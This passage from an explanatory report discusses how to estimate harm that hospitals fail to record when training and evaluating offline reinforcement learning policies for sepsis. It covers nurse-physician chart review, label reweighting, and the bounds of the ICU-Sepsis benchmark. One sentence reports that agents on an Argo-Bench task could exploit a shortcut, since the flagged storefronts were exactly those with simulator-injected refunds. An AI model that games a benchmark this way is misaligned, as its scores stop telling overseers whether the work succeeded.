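HHS OIG used the same two-stage review in Indian Health Service hospitals. Nurses looked for "triggers", clinical clues such as a documented fall, and physicians then judged the flagged records. Step 4 adds the random quarter to this design to show how much harm the nurses overlook.

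Say the 400 sampled stays include 24 with an incident report, all of which the physicians confirm as harmful. The nurses flag 120 of the other 376, and the physicians find harm in 39 of those. They also read 64 of the 256 unflagged charts and find harm in two, which implies about eight among all 256. That makes 47 harmful stays out of 376. The formula for combining known cases with a random sample gives

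$$\hat N = 600+47\times\frac{9{,}400}{376}=1{,}775$$

with a rough 95 percent interval of 1,380 to 2,170. The incident reports captured about a third of the harm. The physicians' normalised cost is really about 1.8, and even the low end of the interval is well over the limit. BC-Safe would not solve the problem, because 12.5 percent of the 9,400 stays labelled safe were harmful. A perfect imitation of those stays would have a normalised cost of 1.25.

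Next, the hospitals break the total down by type of harm. In this example, most of the missing harm is fluid overload, in which too much fluid collects in the lungs and tissues.

| Harm | In incident reports | Unreported in sample | Estimated total | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid overload | 100 | 30 | 850 | 12% |
| All other harm | 500 | 17 | 925 | 54% |

A learner trained on the raw labels would greatly underestimate the risk of giving fluids. The simplest correction is to count each reported case of fluid overload as 8.5 cases and each other reported harm as 1.85, so that the totals are correct. This assumes that reported cases resemble unreported ones of the same type. Because the sample contains so few cases, the true multiplier for fluid overload could be between about 5 and 12, so the hospitals should train policies at both ends of that range.

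To test how much the policy depends on these labels, they would remove 50 of the 100 fluid-overload labels and retrain. In a separate run, they would remove 50 of all 600 labels at random, so only about eight of those removed would be for fluid overload. If the policy gives much more fluid after the first run but changes little after the second, it depends heavily on the labels that staff are worst at recording.

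Hospitals can't score these policies the way DSRL does, because nobody has a simulator with the true effect of every treatment. The nearest substitute is ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that turns real intensive-care records into 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment occur more than 20 times in the records, so the benchmark uses assumed results for the rest. By default, it assigns a rare treatment the average result of the common ones in the same state. It can instead be set to assume that a rare treatment always leads to death.

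The choice between these rules can decide the outcome of a comparison. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) found in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* that random treatment had a survival rate of 78.0 percent under the averaging rule and 0.8 percent under the death rule, while the physicians' policy had rates of 78.2 and 41.6 percent. The death rule gives a lower bound whatever the rare treatments do. The averaging rule gives an upper bound if rare treatments are no better than the common ones they replace. Without that assumption, only 6.6 percent of comparisons involving rare treatments had a clear winner.

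The same team found that policies restricted to common treatments get the same score under either rule. The hospitals should therefore restrict all their policies this way before comparing them. This removes one source of doubt but leaves others, because even the results for common treatments come from records in which sicker patients received different care. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that random policies sometimes beat learned ones, depending on the reward and the evaluation method. ICU-Sepsis also scores only survival, so it can't show whether a policy causes fluid overload.

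Step 7 is therefore essential. Silent running can't show what the policy's advice would have done to patients, but it lets physicians catch plainly dangerous recommendations. Zhao adds that a limit on average harm may be too weak where a rare violation is severe, and that absolute clinical prohibitions shouldn't be just large penalties, because enough reward may outweigh a penalty.

### Specialist review or planted errors

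The sepsis audit uses no planted records, and there is a good case for leaving them out. A hospital can't plant harm that its staff don't recognise as harm, and this kind of harm made up the largest group of missed events in the HHS OIG study. Reviewers who shared the staff's definition of harm might find every planted event and still miss the opioid sedation and surgical complications.

Planted fraud has practical drawbacks too. *Corporate Fraud Detection* avoids relabelling known frauds to simulate hidden ones, because frauds are already scarce and this would leave even fewer examples to learn from. In another *Argo-Bench* task, the 98 storefronts at issue were exactly those with refunds injected by the simulator, which gave the agents a shortcut. *Argo-Bench* does not treat success on this task as evidence that the same approach would catch real fraud.

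Independent records have been better at exposing omissions. Medicare claims revealed thousands of unreported falls, and video showed the dragging that Cruise left out. Neither check required anyone to predict what a hidden violation would look like, but someone had to know which second record to request.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from image labelling. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* trained a detector on simulated errors, and it still beat existing methods on real ones. Specialists also make mistakes, and their own reports won't show how many. For harms with an agreed definition, such as a fall with a fracture, the hospital could measure how often reviewers miss them by planting a few charts with known answers. For harms that physicians still argue about, the hospital has to settle the definition first, because until then a planted chart has no correct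 answer.
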